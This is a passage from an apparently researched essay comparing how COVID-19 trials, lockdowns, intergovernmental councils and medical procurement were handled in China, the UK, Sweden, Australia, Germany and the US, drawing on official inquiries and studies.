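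Six other randomized trials of steroids found no difference in deaths, according to *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients*. Researchers who pooled the trials found fewer deaths, but that result depended heavily on RECOVERY's patients. The comparison is a little unfair because some of the small trials stopped recruiting when RECOVERY's result came out. They might otherwise have grown larger, though they would have taken longer.

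The announcement also came quickly. The steering committee closed the dexamethasone group on 8 June, and the University of Oxford's *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020) made the result public on 16 June. A preprint followed on 22 June and a journal article on 17 July. The WHO recommended steroids for severe cases in September.

RECOVERY had weaknesses. It had no placebo, and doctors and patients knew who was receiving the drug. *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* adds that the investigators grouped together patients who needed very different amounts of oxygen, and that death rates in the usual-care group were high. Knowing who received the drug matters less when the outcome is death, because death is hard to misjudge. The other problems are reasons to repeat the trial elsewhere, so some duplication would have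 been worthwhile. The trial continued and found that higher steroid doses harmed patients who needed oxygen but no ventilatory support, as *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)* (2025) recounts.

Hospitals in different countries can follow a common trial protocol. The WHO's Solidarity trial had enrolled 11,330 patients at 405 hospitals in 30 countries by early October 2020. The RECOVERY trial had enrolled nearly as many in the UK alone four months earlier. The UK had a very large first wave, and its hospitals already shared a funder and a research network, while Solidarity needed approval in each country.

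### Why trials needed a center and sequencing didn't

Duplicated work does far more harm in some parts of science than in others. Four laboratories that sequenced the same virus used a little extra machine time and checked each other's results. But hundreds of hospitals running separate drug trials used up patients, most of whom could contribute to only one comparison of a given drug. An investigator with a 60-patient trial got a publication, while patients everywhere waited longer to learn whether the drug worked. The harm spilled over to others, as it does when one region leaves its bars open.

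Sharing information openly did not stop investigators from duplicating trials. *Open science saves lives* argues that preprints reduce waste by letting researchers see what others are working on. That is plausible for laboratory work, but investigators already had to register most trials publicly, so anyone planning another hydroxychloroquine study could have looked up the many others. They lacked a reason to give up their own study and join someone else's. In the UK, the chief medical officers' letter, public funding and a form that took minutes to complete gave them one.

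RECOVERY's organizers controlled the protocol and the randomization, but they let hospitals decide whether to join and let doctors exclude a drug they thought unsafe for a patient. GISAID also sets common rules for thousands of independent contributors, but it can cut off a user on whom public health agencies rely, and that user can appeal only to GISAID's own board. Genome databases need shared formats, stable funding and a way to credit contributors, but they don't obviously need a single gatekeeper. GenBank has operated without one for decades, though fewer countries chose to send their data there than to GISAID.

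## Decision and correction in China, the United Kingdom and Sweden

Scientists everywhere could read the published genomes, preprints and trial results, but each country still had to decide what to close and when. China, the United Kingdom and Sweden are all unitary states, yet they left that decision to different people. In China, the Communist Party's national leadership took control in late January 2020. In the United Kingdom, the prime minister and a small circle around him decided, relying heavily on one group of experts. In Sweden, a public health agency led and ministers mostly followed. All three countries reacted late to their first wave, though China acted two months before the others, and all three later had to correct their own mistakes.

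### China's lockdown and its exit

On 23 January 2020, three days after confirming that the virus passed between people, the Chinese authorities sealed off Wuhan, a city of about 11 million. They soon extended the lockdown to most of Hubei province. Few governments could have done this, but the lockdown came 25 days after the hospitals' warning of 29 December, and local officials had spent much of that time suppressing reports. The mayor estimated that five million people left the city before the lockdown.

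After that, the central government corrected local failures ruthlessly, replacing the Party chiefs of both Hubei and Wuhan in February. It then followed a zero-COVID policy for almost three years, using mass testing, strict quarantine and repeated lockdowns to stamp out each outbreak. By 28 November 2022 China had recorded a little more than 30,000 deaths, according to Cosmos, while the United States, with less than a quarter of the population, had recorded over a million.

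The policy made less sense once the Omicron variant reached China in early 2022. Omicron spread so easily that stopping it required much harsher measures, such as confining most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for about two months. Vaccines had existed for over a year, so the best remaining reason to keep the virus out was to gain time to vaccinate older people. China used that time poorly, and in late November 2022 only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster.

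Questioning China's zero-COVID policy in public was risky. In May 2022 the Communist Party's top leaders told officials to fight any talk that questioned it. When the WHO's Director-General called the policy unsustainable that month, Chinese censors removed his remarks from social media. In late November a fire killed ten people in Urumqi, where residents had lived under restrictions for more than three months, and protests broke out in several cities. On 7 December the government dropped most of its rules. The protests may have forced the change, but infections were also reaching record levels and the economy was suffering, so it is hard to say how much the protests mattered.

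Nobody knows how many people died in the following weeks. The government reported about 60,000 COVID-19 deaths up to 12 January 2023. Outside researchers used several methods and estimated far higher numbers. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (2023) estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the first two months. Scimex's *When China's zero COVID-19 policy ended death rates may have spiked* explains that the researchers combined obituaries from three universities with search engine data. One reader of the paper objected that deaths on the campuses had risen much more steeply than searches about death, which makes it hard to extrapolate from professors to the whole country.

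A second team estimated 1.41 million deaths, with a 95 percent range of 1.14 to 1.73 million, according to CIDRAP's *Study estimates 1.4 million deaths shortly after zero-COVID ended in China*. The team started from Chinese surveillance data suggesting that the virus infected about 90 percent of the population within 35 days. People aged 80 and over accounted for some 800,000 of the estimated deaths. *Estimated excess deaths due to COVID-19 among the urban population* covers only city dwellers and extrapolates from deaths among members of the Chinese Academy of Engineering to reach 917,000, with a range of 425,000 to 1.45 million. Even the low end of that range is five times the 81,000 hospital deaths that China officially reported for roughly the same weeks.

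The true death toll is probably around one or two million. Even 1.87 million deaths among 1.4 billion people is about 1.3 per 1,000, less than half the rate the United States had recorded before China reopened. Zero-COVID therefore probably saved a great many lives, even counting the deaths that followed its end. The government's mistake was to keep the policy after it had served its purpose and then drop it within days, in winter, when so many of the oldest people were poorly protected. Some of them would have died in any reopening, but fewer would have died if the government had spent the summer of 2022 vaccinating them and stocking antiviral drugs.

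### The United Kingdom's single channel of advice

An international index ranked the United Kingdom second in the world for pandemic preparedness in 2019, but by the start of 2021 the country had one of the highest reported death rates in the world (Jörden, 2024, *Picking up the pieces*). The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry led by former appeal court judge Heather Hallett, has been investigating what went wrong, one subject at a time. It published its first report, on preparedness, on 18 July 2024.

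That report concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", as quoted by the Western Standard. Planners had concentrated on influenza. They expected a flu pandemic to spread too fast to stop, so they planned mainly to cope with its effects and built no large-scale system for testing and tracing. Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry groupthink and churn fuelled UK government's poor pandemic response* adds that the inquiry called groupthink a "systemic flaw". The inquiry also found that ministers and civil servants changed jobs so often that the government lost the lessons of its own emergency exercises.

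The inquiry's second report, published on 20 November 2025, covers how ministers made decisions. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, describes the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) as the main route by which scientific advice reached them. SAGE first met about the virus on 22 January 2020, the day before Wuhan's lockdown, and held 105 meetings over the next two years, with contributions from more than 350 scientists. Its official output was minutes written as a consensus statement. A review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic had recommended a single rounded statement, which is quick to read and makes it harder for ministers to choose an expert who agrees with them.

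The drawback is that everyone depends on which experts are appointed. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser and SAGE's chair, acknowledged a tendency to appoint experts whom officials already knew. Leon Danon, a member of the modeling subgroup, told the inquiry that epidemiologists from two London institutions dominated it and that this made the advice less robust.

SAGE also had to guess what the government wanted. John Edmunds, one of its modelers, said the modeling subgroup was slow to study lockdowns in detail because it wasn't clear that ministers would accept such a radical measure. In early March the modelers therefore spent too little time on the policy that the government adopted later that month. Ministers needed to tell the scientists their aims as well as hear from them how bad the epidemic could get.

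A submission that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published defends SAGE, arguing that nobody had offered a convincing alternative and that SAGE's job was to advise, never to decide. Hallett largely agreed, finding that SAGE provided high-quality advice under intense pressure and needed no fundamental change. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, warned that inviting every possible representative group would have left less room for real argument. That is a good reason to keep meetings small, but the members could still be chosen from a wider range of people.

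Scotland's first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, set up her own advisory group because she couldn't question SAGE's scientists directly and found their advice not tailored enough to Scotland. Northern Ireland had no such group until 27 April. Its health department's chief scientific adviser had been on sick leave until a month earlier, and his illness delayed local scientific advice to the government.

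### The lockdown of 23 March

By 13 March it was clear that the United Kingdom had several times more cases than officials had thought. On 16 March the government advised people to isolate and keep their distance, and on 23 March it ordered a lockdown. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the lockdown was justified but should have come a week earlier. Firmer restrictions before then, while cases were few, might have shortened the lockdown or even made it unnecessary.

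The inquiry cites modeling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020, or 48 percent of the first wave's total. By that estimate, the week's delay roughly doubled the death toll, whereas a three-day doubling time implies fivefold growth in a week. People had already begun to avoid one another before the lockdown, especially after the advice of 16 March, which probably explains much of the difference.

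Some critics objected to how confidently the inquiry presented the estimate. Its executive summary said that modeling "has established" the reduction, and the country's statistics regulator complained that this conveyed too much certainty. The inquiry replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that it had been trying to condense an 800-page report, and noted that the regulator did not dispute its conclusions. The complaint was fair, because a model can estimate what would have happened under another policy but can't establish it.

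Others doubt that the effect was large. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports the view of Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, that the inquiry treated speculative modeling as settled fact. The 23,000 figure, the inquiry's best known, came from Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, one of the two institutions that Danon had named. That team belonged to the narrow circle of advisers that the inquiry criticized. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) says the inquiry ignored peer-reviewed studies of lockdowns and deaths, and cites a meta-analysis that found only about 3 percent fewer deaths.

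An average over many places can't show how much difference one week would have made in England in mid-March, when infections were growing very fast. But the skeptics' concern about voluntary caution is reasonable, because a model can easily overstate how many lives the legal order saved if fear would have kept people at home anyway. The case for acting sooner is much stronger than the case for the exact figure of 23,000.

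### Four governments in the autumn of 2020

Ignorance can excuse some of the UK government's delay in March, but not its response in the autumn. The inquiry found that it imposed weak restrictions in England despite warnings, and that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented the national lockdown that began on 5 November. Each of the four nations set its own health rules, which allows a rough comparison. The Welsh government was advised on 5 October to tighten restrictions but waited until 23 October. Northern Ireland's ministers were divided and chose a four-week closure after advisers had asked for six weeks. Scotland quickly brought in strict local measures, and its cases grew more gradually, so it avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

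The United Kingdom's four governments could decide separately, and one made a better decision that the other three could have copied. But having four governments did not protect any of them from the Alpha variant. All four recognized the threat only when infections were critical, and all returned to lockdown. They were watching much the same evidence and relying on much the same advisers.

The four governments of the United Kingdom did better in the spring of 2021, when the Delta variant appeared and they postponed planned relaxations so that more people could get vaccinated first. They had taken about a year and two more lockdowns to learn this, partly because of how the center of the UK government worked. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry describes a "toxic and chaotic culture" there and finds that the prime minister often sidelined his cabinet, whose members might have questioned his decisions.

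Information also failed to reach the people carrying out the response. British emergency planning was supposed to leave decisions to the lowest suitable level, but Jörden and her colleagues found that the central government withheld its worst-case estimates of infections and deaths from local emergency planners because it feared leaks to the press. A chief constable complained that he had to order body bags without knowing how many people might die. Some local teams built their own models or relied on Google. Without access to the government's assumptions, local officials also couldn't point out errors in them.

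The UK government (2026) responded to the second report on 25 March 2026. It acknowledged that the report exposed a failure to respond quickly enough.

### Sweden's agency and its missing emergency powers

Swedish ministers have less direct control over their agencies than ministers in most countries. The constitution forbids the government, and even parliament, from telling an agency how to apply the law in a particular case. In 2020 it gave the government extra powers in war but had no provision for a peacetime emergency. The Communicable Diseases Act let officials isolate infected people but gave them no general power to close shops. It also required measures to be based on science and proven experience, which nobody had for a new virus.

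The Public Health Agency therefore took the lead, with advice that it expected people to follow voluntarily. It asked them to work from home if they could and to keep their distance. Upper secondary schools and universities taught remotely, but schools for younger children stayed open. The government did not cut the limit on public gatherings to 50 people until 29 March. Sweden's Coronavirus Commission (2022), the government-appointed panel that reviewed the response, found it remarkable that this took so long.

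The Commission rejected the constitution as an excuse, concluding that the government can steer its agencies quite firmly and could have overcome the obstacles to leading. In its view, ministers accepted the agency's assessments almost without criticism until late autumn. One person, the agency's Director-General, was responsible for those assessments. The agency appointed an outside reference group on 17 April, but it had already settled on its approach, and the group met too seldom to make much difference.

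The same government acted quickly on the economy, while the agency waited for evidence on disease control. On 11 March, a day after the agency raised its assessment of the risk of community spread from moderate to very high, ministers announced extra money for municipalities and regions. Large support packages followed within weeks. Ministers put speed ahead of precision and eventually used only about half of the more than 300 billion kronor set aside for 2020. Both responses came in the same month under the same constitution, so legal structure can't explain the difference. Economic officials had learned from the financial crisis a decade earlier to act before they were sure.

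Responsibility below the national level in Sweden was badly fragmented. Some 290 municipalities handled infection control in their care for older people, while 21 regions provided the doctors. The regions also argued with the national government over who would pay for testing and insisted on a written promise of funding. Large-scale testing began only when the first wave was over, which the Commission called a "complete failure".

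Older people in care homes suffered most. The agency had hoped to shield them while the virus circulated among everyone else, but the Commission found that it had done little to plan for this. Some residents never had a doctor assess their needs, and some didn't receive hospital treatment that could have helped them. In its first report, described by The Local, the Commission found that Sweden had failed to protect its elderly and named the general spread of the virus as a major cause. In its second, in October 2021, it said that the measures of spring 2020 came late. The Local's *Insufficient and late* (2021) notes that Sweden's deaths by then far exceeded those in the other Nordic countries.

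Ministers were also slow to change policy in the autumn. On 8 October 2020 they saw information suggesting that the epidemic could become worse than the agency's worst-case scenario, but they did little in response. They had decided that an emergency law from the spring was too difficult to use, but did not start work on a replacement until August. The temporary Pandemic Act, which allowed wider compulsory closures, took effect in January 2021, well into the second wave. By late autumn, however, the government had begun to act without waiting for a request from the agency, banning evening alcohol sales in restaurants and limiting public gatherings to eight people.

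### The Corona Commission's mixed verdict

In its final report of February 2022, Sweden's Corona Commission judged that relying mainly on voluntary measures was fundamentally right and left people with more freedom than elsewhere, but that the measures were too few and too late. It said the government should have told people returning from skiing holidays in late February 2020 to stay at home for at least a week, and should have temporarily closed restaurants, shopping centers and similar indoor places in mid-March.

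Sweden's death rate was at times among the highest in Europe in the spring of 2020, but its excess mortality over 2020 and 2021 was among the lowest. The Commission noted that many countries with long or repeated lockdowns fared worse than Sweden, and it doubted that such lockdowns were necessary. It did not dismiss early action, however, since a short closure in March could have slowed the virus while officials organized testing and protected care homes.

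The good two-year result is also weak evidence for letting an agency lead, because by the later waves the government had taken over more decisions and the rules had become stricter. The Commission did not examine the fourth wave or vaccination, which mattered increasingly in the second year.

### Why legal power did not settle the speed

Lack of legal power explains little of the delay in any of these countries. China's leaders could have closed Wuhan in early January. The British government based its lockdown on a public health law from 1984, so it could have acted a week earlier. Sweden did lack the power to close shops, but it could have lowered the limit on gatherings sooner, and parliament passed the spring emergency law within about two weeks of the government's proposal. Centralized power shortened the time between deciding and acting, to three days in China's case. It did not help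 leaders decide, and in 2022 it let China's leaders keep a failing policy going in every province at once.

How a government treats dissent seems to affect how it corrects its policies. In China, people who questioned the policy could lose their jobs or be detained, and the government changed course only when the policy was already breaking down. British scientists could disagree openly, but ministers read agreed minutes in which their disagreements had been softened, and the cabinet, which might have pressed for more, was often absent. Swedish researchers criticized the Public Health Agency loudly in the newspapers from April 2020, but neither the agency nor the government had to answer them or had a routine for taking their warnings into account. Three countries are too few to prove that the treatment of dissent made the difference, and some of the people who challenged official advice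 in 2020 were badly wrong.

The British and Swedish reviews recommend fairly similar reforms. Both would concentrate authority while widening the range of people who can tell those in charge that a policy isn't working. The Swedish Commission recommends a new central body that could issue binding instructions to agencies in a crisis, but it also wants the government to take advice from more than one authority. Hallett recommends clearer decision-making structures in each of the four nations, a register of experts filled through open calls, and representatives of the devolved governments at SAGE from the first day.

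The United Kingdom and Sweden also paid for outsiders to examine their mistakes in public, which China has not done. The British inquiry reported on the first lockdown more than five years later and had by then cost over £200 million. Sweden's Commission reported sooner, but officials in the government's offices were reluctant to hand over documents, and it struggled to tell which records they were withholding and which had never existed.

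## Joint decisions by national and regional governments in Australia and Germany

Australia and Germany are federations in which the states and Länder run the schools, hospitals and most of the police. A national leader who wanted a lockdown in March 2020 needed the cooperation of the regional heads of government, and both countries brought them together in an intergovernmental council. Such a council is meant to produce common action without taking powers away from the regions. Both councils achieved this in March, when every government feared the same thing, but neither could bind the governments once they wanted different things. Australia's states then set their own policies behind closed state borders, while Germany's parliament eventually wrote the main restrictions into federal law.

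### How the two councils worked

Prime Minister Scott Morrison proposed Australia's National Cabinet on 13 March 2020, at a meeting of the Council of Australian Governments (COAG), which it would replace. COAG usually met twice a year and sat above more than 40 ministerial councils and forums, each with its own committees of officials. Padula (2021), in *The National Cabinet and COVID-19*, quotes the premier of Victoria as calling COAG "a forum where nothing got done". National Cabinet met by teleconference, every few days at first. Morrison later discontinued the officials' meetings that had prepared COAG's decisions. Germany used the existing regular meetings of its 16 state premiers, which Chancellor Angela Merkel now joined much more often than usual.

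| | Australia's National Cabinet | Germany's conference of premiers with the chancellor |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Prime minister, six state premiers, two territory chief ministers | Chancellor and the heads of the 16 Länder governments |
| Legal force | None of its own | None of its own |
| Agenda | Prime minister chairs; members agree on when to meet | Officials of both levels negotiate a draft resolution beforehand |
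| Decision rule | Seeks consensus but doesn't require it | Seeks general agreement; a Land can add a dissenting statement |
| Expert advice | A committee of the national and regional chief health officers, plus the Treasury | The national disease agency, plus scientists invited to particular meetings |
| Who carries decisions out | States and territories, with local councils | Länder, with local health offices |

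Neither National Cabinet nor its German counterpart could force a state government to carry out joint decisions, although National Cabinet had stricter formal rules. Morrison made it a committee of the federal cabinet, whose members must publicly support its decisions or resign. But he couldn't dismiss premiers, because they answered to their own parliaments, and according to the federal Cabinet Handbook, National Cabinet took no powers away from any government. In Germany, the agreements were openly non-binding. Each Land turned them into its own regulations under the federal Infection Protection Act and could leave parts out.

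The Australian government did have money to offer. On 13 March it agreed to pay half of the states' extra health costs.

### March 2020

National Cabinet first met on 15 March. On the advice of the health officers' committee, it restricted mass gatherings and told everyone arriving from abroad to isolate for two weeks. By 20 March cases were doubling every three to four days, and the premiers of Victoria and New South Wales, Daniel Andrews and Gladys Berejiklian, thought the country was moving too slowly. They came from opposing parties, but both expected voters to blame them first if hospitals collapsed.

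On 22 March Andrews announced that Victoria would shut all non-essential activities within 48 hours, and Berejiklian was considering something similar. Morrison, who worried about job losses and children missing school, brought the next National Cabinet meeting forward to that evening. The leaders agreed to close hospitality and recreation venues across the country. They agreed much less on schools, which would stay open, although Victoria started its holidays early and New South Wales encouraged parents to keep children at home.

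In Germany, Merkel and the premiers held their first joint meeting on the pandemic on 12 March. Bavaria announced stay-at-home rules on 20 March, and two days later she and the premiers agreed to ban most public gatherings of more than two people. In both countries, one or two regional governments moved first, and the council extended stricter rules to the rest within days. Both councils would probably have been slower if members had needed everyone's permission to act.

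Regional leaders also proposed policies. Some Australians returning from abroad weren't isolating properly, so Andrews suggested compulsory quarantine in hotels. The other leaders adopted the idea, each state ran its own program, and the first travellers entered quarantine at the end of March. New daily cases fell from 464 on 28 March to about 10 a month later.

How much credit National Cabinet deserves is uncertain. The political scientist Narelle Miragliotta and her colleagues, cited by Padula, argued that COAG could also have met often, by video and with experts present, and that the emergency itself produced the cooperation. The federal government also closed the international border on its own authority on 20 March. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *COVID-19 Response Inquiry Summary Report*, witnesses repeatedly told the inquiry that this was the most important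 decision of the response.

### Closed borders between Australian states

Tasmania was the first state to close its border to other Australians, on 20 March. From 5 April, Western Australia barred everyone who lacked an exemption. The states acted unilaterally and without preparation, because pre-pandemic planners had ruled out border closures, thinking people were unlikely to tolerate them.

Closing a state's border reduces spillovers between states, which are a reason to make decisions centrally. If few infected people can cross, the state keeps most of the benefit of its own lockdown and suffers less from its neighbors' mistakes. The area it governs is then closer to matching the area of the epidemic, which was the first of Vincent Ostrom's conditions. But much of the harm falls on people outside the state, who can't reach a job or a dying parent and can't vote against the premier who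 closed the border.

In the winter of 2020, infections escaped from Victoria's hotel quarantine and started a second wave. The state spent 112 days in lockdown before it got back to zero cases. The lockdown and closed borders helped keep the virus out of the other states, where life was close to normal. By mid-December Australia had recorded about 28,000 cases and 908 deaths, with most of those deaths in Victoria.

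Morrison's government wanted the state borders open, partly to revive domestic tourism. It could argue from section 92 of the constitution, under which trade and movement among the states "shall be absolutely free". When the businessman Clive Palmer challenged Western Australia's closure in May 2020, the federal government joined the case on his side, then withdrew. A Federal Court judge examined the facts and found the closure reasonably necessary and effective, as Bar News' *Constitutional Algebra* explains. In the High Court of Australia's *Palmer v The State of Western Australia* (2021), every judge agreed that the burden on movement was justified in an epidemic.

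Australia therefore had an independent body to settle the conflict, which the WHO's members lacked. But the High Court did not rule until 6 November 2020, seven months after the border closed. It also ruled on the state's emergency law rather than the details of the closure, so it gave the premiers little guidance on how long a closure could last or who should get an exemption.

### Reopening and secrecy

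Australian leaders found it harder to agree on how to end restrictions than on how to start them. In July 2021 they adopted a road map for reopening, based on joint health and economic modeling, that tied each step to the share of adults vaccinated. New South Wales and Western Australia both agreed to the plan but carried it out differently. New South Wales, in the middle of a Delta outbreak, ended its lockdown in October, days after reaching the first target of 70 percent. Western Australia, which had almost no cases and could still avoid an epidemic, kept its border largely closed until March 2022.

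Australians also had trouble finding out how National Cabinet worked. Senator Rex Patrick asked for its records, including those on how it made decisions, whether any government had a veto and whether decisions were binding, according to The Conversation's *Nowhere to hide*. The prime minister's department refused, saying they were cabinet documents. On 5 August 2021 Justice Richard White, sitting in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, overturned the refusal.

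According to Neilsen (2021) in *COAG Legislation Amendment Bill 2021*, White reasoned that calling a group a cabinet didn't make it a committee of the federal cabinet, and that COAG had created National Cabinet by resolution. White also read the disputed minutes and found nothing in them to support officials' general claims that disclosure would damage relations between governments. By 6 September the department had received another 44 requests for National Cabinet documents (Parliament of Australia, *Question on notice no. 4085*, 2021).

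The government gave Patrick his documents on 2 September and introduced a bill the same day to make such records secret. The bill never became law, but secrecy largely continued, at least in some states. Queensland's government still described National Cabinet's documents as strictly confidential in an answer to the state's parliament after the ruling.

Leaders can change their minds more easily when their discussions are confidential. Morrison thought this was one reason the new body got more done than COAG. But leaders can keep their arguments private and still publish the evidence. Australian governments rarely published the health advice behind their restrictions, and the inquiry's summary on the website of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet lists this among the reasons that trust fell in the second year.

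### The Australian inquiry

An independent panel reported on the national response on 25 October 2024. It judged the response broadly successful and credited National Cabinet with setting its main directions. It also found that the leaders became less united and trusted each other less, and that Morrison's attempts to win agreement on reopening failed partway through the pandemic.

The panel thought the choice of advisers had contributed to this. It argues in the summary from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet that relying mainly on selected public health advice was appropriate at first but later undermined collective decisions. By then the leaders were also weighing jobs, schooling and mental health, and National Cabinet gave these less consistent attention. British ministers had a similar problem with a single channel of advice, though the Australian panel was more concerned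 that the advice left out subjects than that the epidemiologists thought alike.

The panel's main remedy is for the governments to agree in advance on who is responsible for what in a health emergency, with triggers for starting and ending National Cabinet's emergency role. It also wants National Cabinet to consult local government. COAG had included the president of the Australian Local Government Association (ALGA), but National Cabinet left the association out. ALGA's *COVID-19 inquiry findings* (2024) notes the panel's view that the country's 537 councils were critical to carrying out National Cabinet's decisions.

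The report is weakest on the states. Pearls and Irritations' *COVID 19 Response Inquiry Report* (2024) points out that the terms of reference excluded anything the states did without the federal government. The panel still criticized the border closures as inconsistent and lacking in compassion, but it could not examine in detail whether the benefits of particular closures outweighed the harms. This is a serious gap because the states' separate decisions were a large part of Australia's response.

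### Germany compared with Italy

Germany's conference of premiers worked well at first. Katharina Kuhn and Irene Morlino, in *Decentralisation in Times of Crisis*, compared Germany with Italy from March to August 2020. Italian regions have less power than German Länder, so the usual theory predicts fewer conflicts in Italy. They read laws and decrees to see whether the crisis had changed who held which powers. They also analyzed politicians' statements in national newspapers for calls to coordinate, claims of responsibility and attempts to blame others. By both measures, they found more conflict in Italy.

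They explain this mainly by Germany's clearer division of powers, under which the federal parliament writes the infection law and the Länder carry it out. German governments were also used to keeping informal agreements that nobody could enforce. In Italy, where the division of powers was unclear, several regions issued orders in early 2020 that overlapped with or contradicted national ones.

Because Italy's national and regional governments both had the power to close areas, each could blame the other for not doing so. Lombardy's president knew that closing the area around Bergamo was urgent, but he waited for the national decree of 7 and 8 March and later blamed the national government for acting too late. Kuhn and Morlino report that industrial lobbies had pressed Lombardy's authorities to avoid closures. The presidents of Veneto, Lazio and Campania had sealed off local outbreaks themselves,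 so Lombardy could have done so too.

German politicians avoided blame by making decisions jointly. If a joint guideline failed, a state premier who had followed it could share the blame with the others, and matching decisions elsewhere made the premier's own look reasonable. Premiers therefore had a self-interested reason to coordinate when a decision was risky or unpopular, but much less reason when voters wanted restrictions lifted. In May 2020, Merkel and the premiers agreed on a threshold of 50 new infections per 100,000 people in a week as the main guide for reimposing restrictions locally. The states then diverged. Thuringia and Brandenburg lifted their limits on social contact two weeks before the agreed date, while Bavaria added tests for returning vacationers.

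The study is useful evidence about conflict, but it doesn't show which country controlled the virus better. Italy was hit earlier and harder, which would have strained any arrangement. Newspapers also tend to report quarrels. Palermo (2020), in *Devolution and COVID-19*, describes a calmer Italy, where politicians and the public generally supported central direction in March and April, and the main newspapers criticized regions for even small changes that the rules allowed. A country can have many disputes over authority and still follow one policy. The comparison also ends in August 2020, just before Germany's council faced its hardest decisions.

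### Germany from October 2020 to the emergency brake

On 14 October 2020, when Germany had about 5,000 new cases a day, Merkel met the premiers in Berlin. They agreed to close bars early and limit the size of private parties in badly affected districts. Merkel reportedly told them that this was not enough to prevent disaster. They met again two weeks later, when daily cases had roughly tripled, and agreed to close restaurants, bars and leisure venues from 2 November. Cases stopped rising for a while but did not fall, and it was 13 December before the leaders agreed to close schools and most shops. Germany had recorded about 10,000 deaths by the end of October and more than 70,000 by mid-March 2021.

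Early that March, the leaders agreed on steps for reopening, with an "emergency brake" for any district that exceeded 100 new infections per 100,000 people in a week. Some Länder applied it loosely. On 22 March, as the Alpha variant spread, the leaders met for about twelve hours, until the early morning. They agreed on an extended Easter shutdown that made two working days "rest days", although nobody had settled what that meant for wages or food deliveries. Merkel withdrew the plan on 24 March, called it her mistake and apologized.

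The federal government then asked parliament to make the brake binding, and the law took effect on 23 April. It applied automatically in any district with a weekly rate of more than 100 new infections per 100,000 people for three days in a row. Residents could meet only one person from outside their household at a time, and most had to be at home between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. Schools had to stop most classroom teaching when the rate passed 165. A district could release the brake after five working days in a row below the threshold, and the law expired at the end of June.

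By applying one published number to every district, German politicians came close to the central decisions with local variation that Agrawal and colleagues favor and Wallace Oates thought unlikely. The number was flawed because it rose when a district tested more people and did not reflect free hospital beds or how many older residents had been vaccinated.

It is hard to tell how much the law reduced infections. The national rate peaked at about 170 within days of the law's introduction, before any new restriction could have affected the figures. People may have become more careful beforehand, and some Länder had already tightened their rules. Vaccination and warmer weather also helped later.

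Opponents challenged the law before the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld the curfews, contact limits and school closures in November 2021. The judges found that these measures seriously intruded on basic rights but that the danger at the time justified them. They also recognized a child's right to schooling for the first time, which will make long closures harder to defend in future. As in Australia, the courts confirmed that governments had the power to act, but only months after a ruling could have affected the response.

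Germany took longer than Australia to start a national review. In July 2025 the Bundestag, the federal parliament, voted to set up a commission of legislators and outside experts to examine the pandemic response. The commission's final report is due by mid-2027.

### Why agreement broke down

The disagreements only partly followed party lines. The Australian premiers who pushed for faster action in March 2020 came from opposing parties, and Liberal-run Tasmania and South Australia closed their borders, as did Labor-run Queensland and Western Australia. Morrison's Liberal-led government, however, complained mostly about the Labor states. In Germany, the best-known rivals, Markus Söder of Bavaria and Armin Laschet of North Rhine-Westphalia, belonged to allied parties. Both hoped to be those parties' joint candidate for chancellor in 2021, and commentators saw their dispute over easing restrictions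 partly as a contest for the nomination.

Differences in infection rates mattered more. In August 2020 the Länder with many cases wanted stronger federal coordination, while those with few defended their right to ease restrictions faster. This was understandable but mistimed, because an outbreak is easiest to stop while cases are few. Saxony had a mild first wave, but by December it had the highest infection rate in Germany. Infection rates also differed between Australian states, but closed borders made it far less dangerous for a state with no cases to ignore one with many. Commuters travel freely between German districts, so one Land's delay soon affected its neighbours.

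Fatigue made both problems worse. Australians accepted restrictions less readily in the second year, when outbreaks were short and infection rates low, and premiers had more to lose by supporting an unpopular joint position. In Germany, the leaders who produced the Easter plan were exhausted after negotiating the same questions for a year.

Setting triggers in advance would have spared the leaders some of these negotiations, but a trigger needs some legal force. The threshold of 100 had little effect in parts of Germany while it was only an agreement among premiers, but every district had to follow it once it became law. Even a weak council can help with simpler tasks, such as sharing out scarce supplies. The United States had no working council in the spring of 2020, and its states bid against each other for the same equipment.

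## Buying ventilators, masks and vaccines

In March 2020, American states, cities, hospitals and federal agencies competed to buy the same ventilators and masks, often from the same factories in Asia. They bid up prices but got little more equipment in those first weeks, and the buyers with the least money had the most trouble finding any. A single national buyer could have avoided much of this. But the federal government also overpaid when it bought on its own, and countries that pooled their vaccine orders got doses later than those that had ordered first and paid more.

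### The national stockpile

The Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of drugs and medical equipment, is meant to supplement state supplies in an emergency, and it never held enough for the whole country. According to *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, managers had a fairly flat budget and spent it mainly on products that are hard to buy commercially, such as anthrax and smallpox treatments. They expected hospitals to buy masks on the open market. That works after a hurricane, when the rest of the country has masks to spare, but not when every hospital runs short at once. To save money, most hospitals also kept as little in storage as they could.

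In August 2019, federal and state agencies rehearsed a flu pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. They concluded that American factories could not make enough protective equipment and that other countries would keep theirs. HHS circulated the findings in January 2020, too late for anyone to act on them. The group of agencies that advised the stockpile on what to buy did not meet from 2018 to 2020.

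Between 11 and 24 March, the stockpile's staff sent out about 90 percent of the supplies useful against COVID-19, including 12 million N95 masks, 30 million other masks and 5 million gowns. There was less than one N95 for each of the country's roughly 18 million health workers. The staff adapted an influenza plan that divided supplies by population. New York State had about 6 percent of the country's people but nearly half of its known cases by 24 March.

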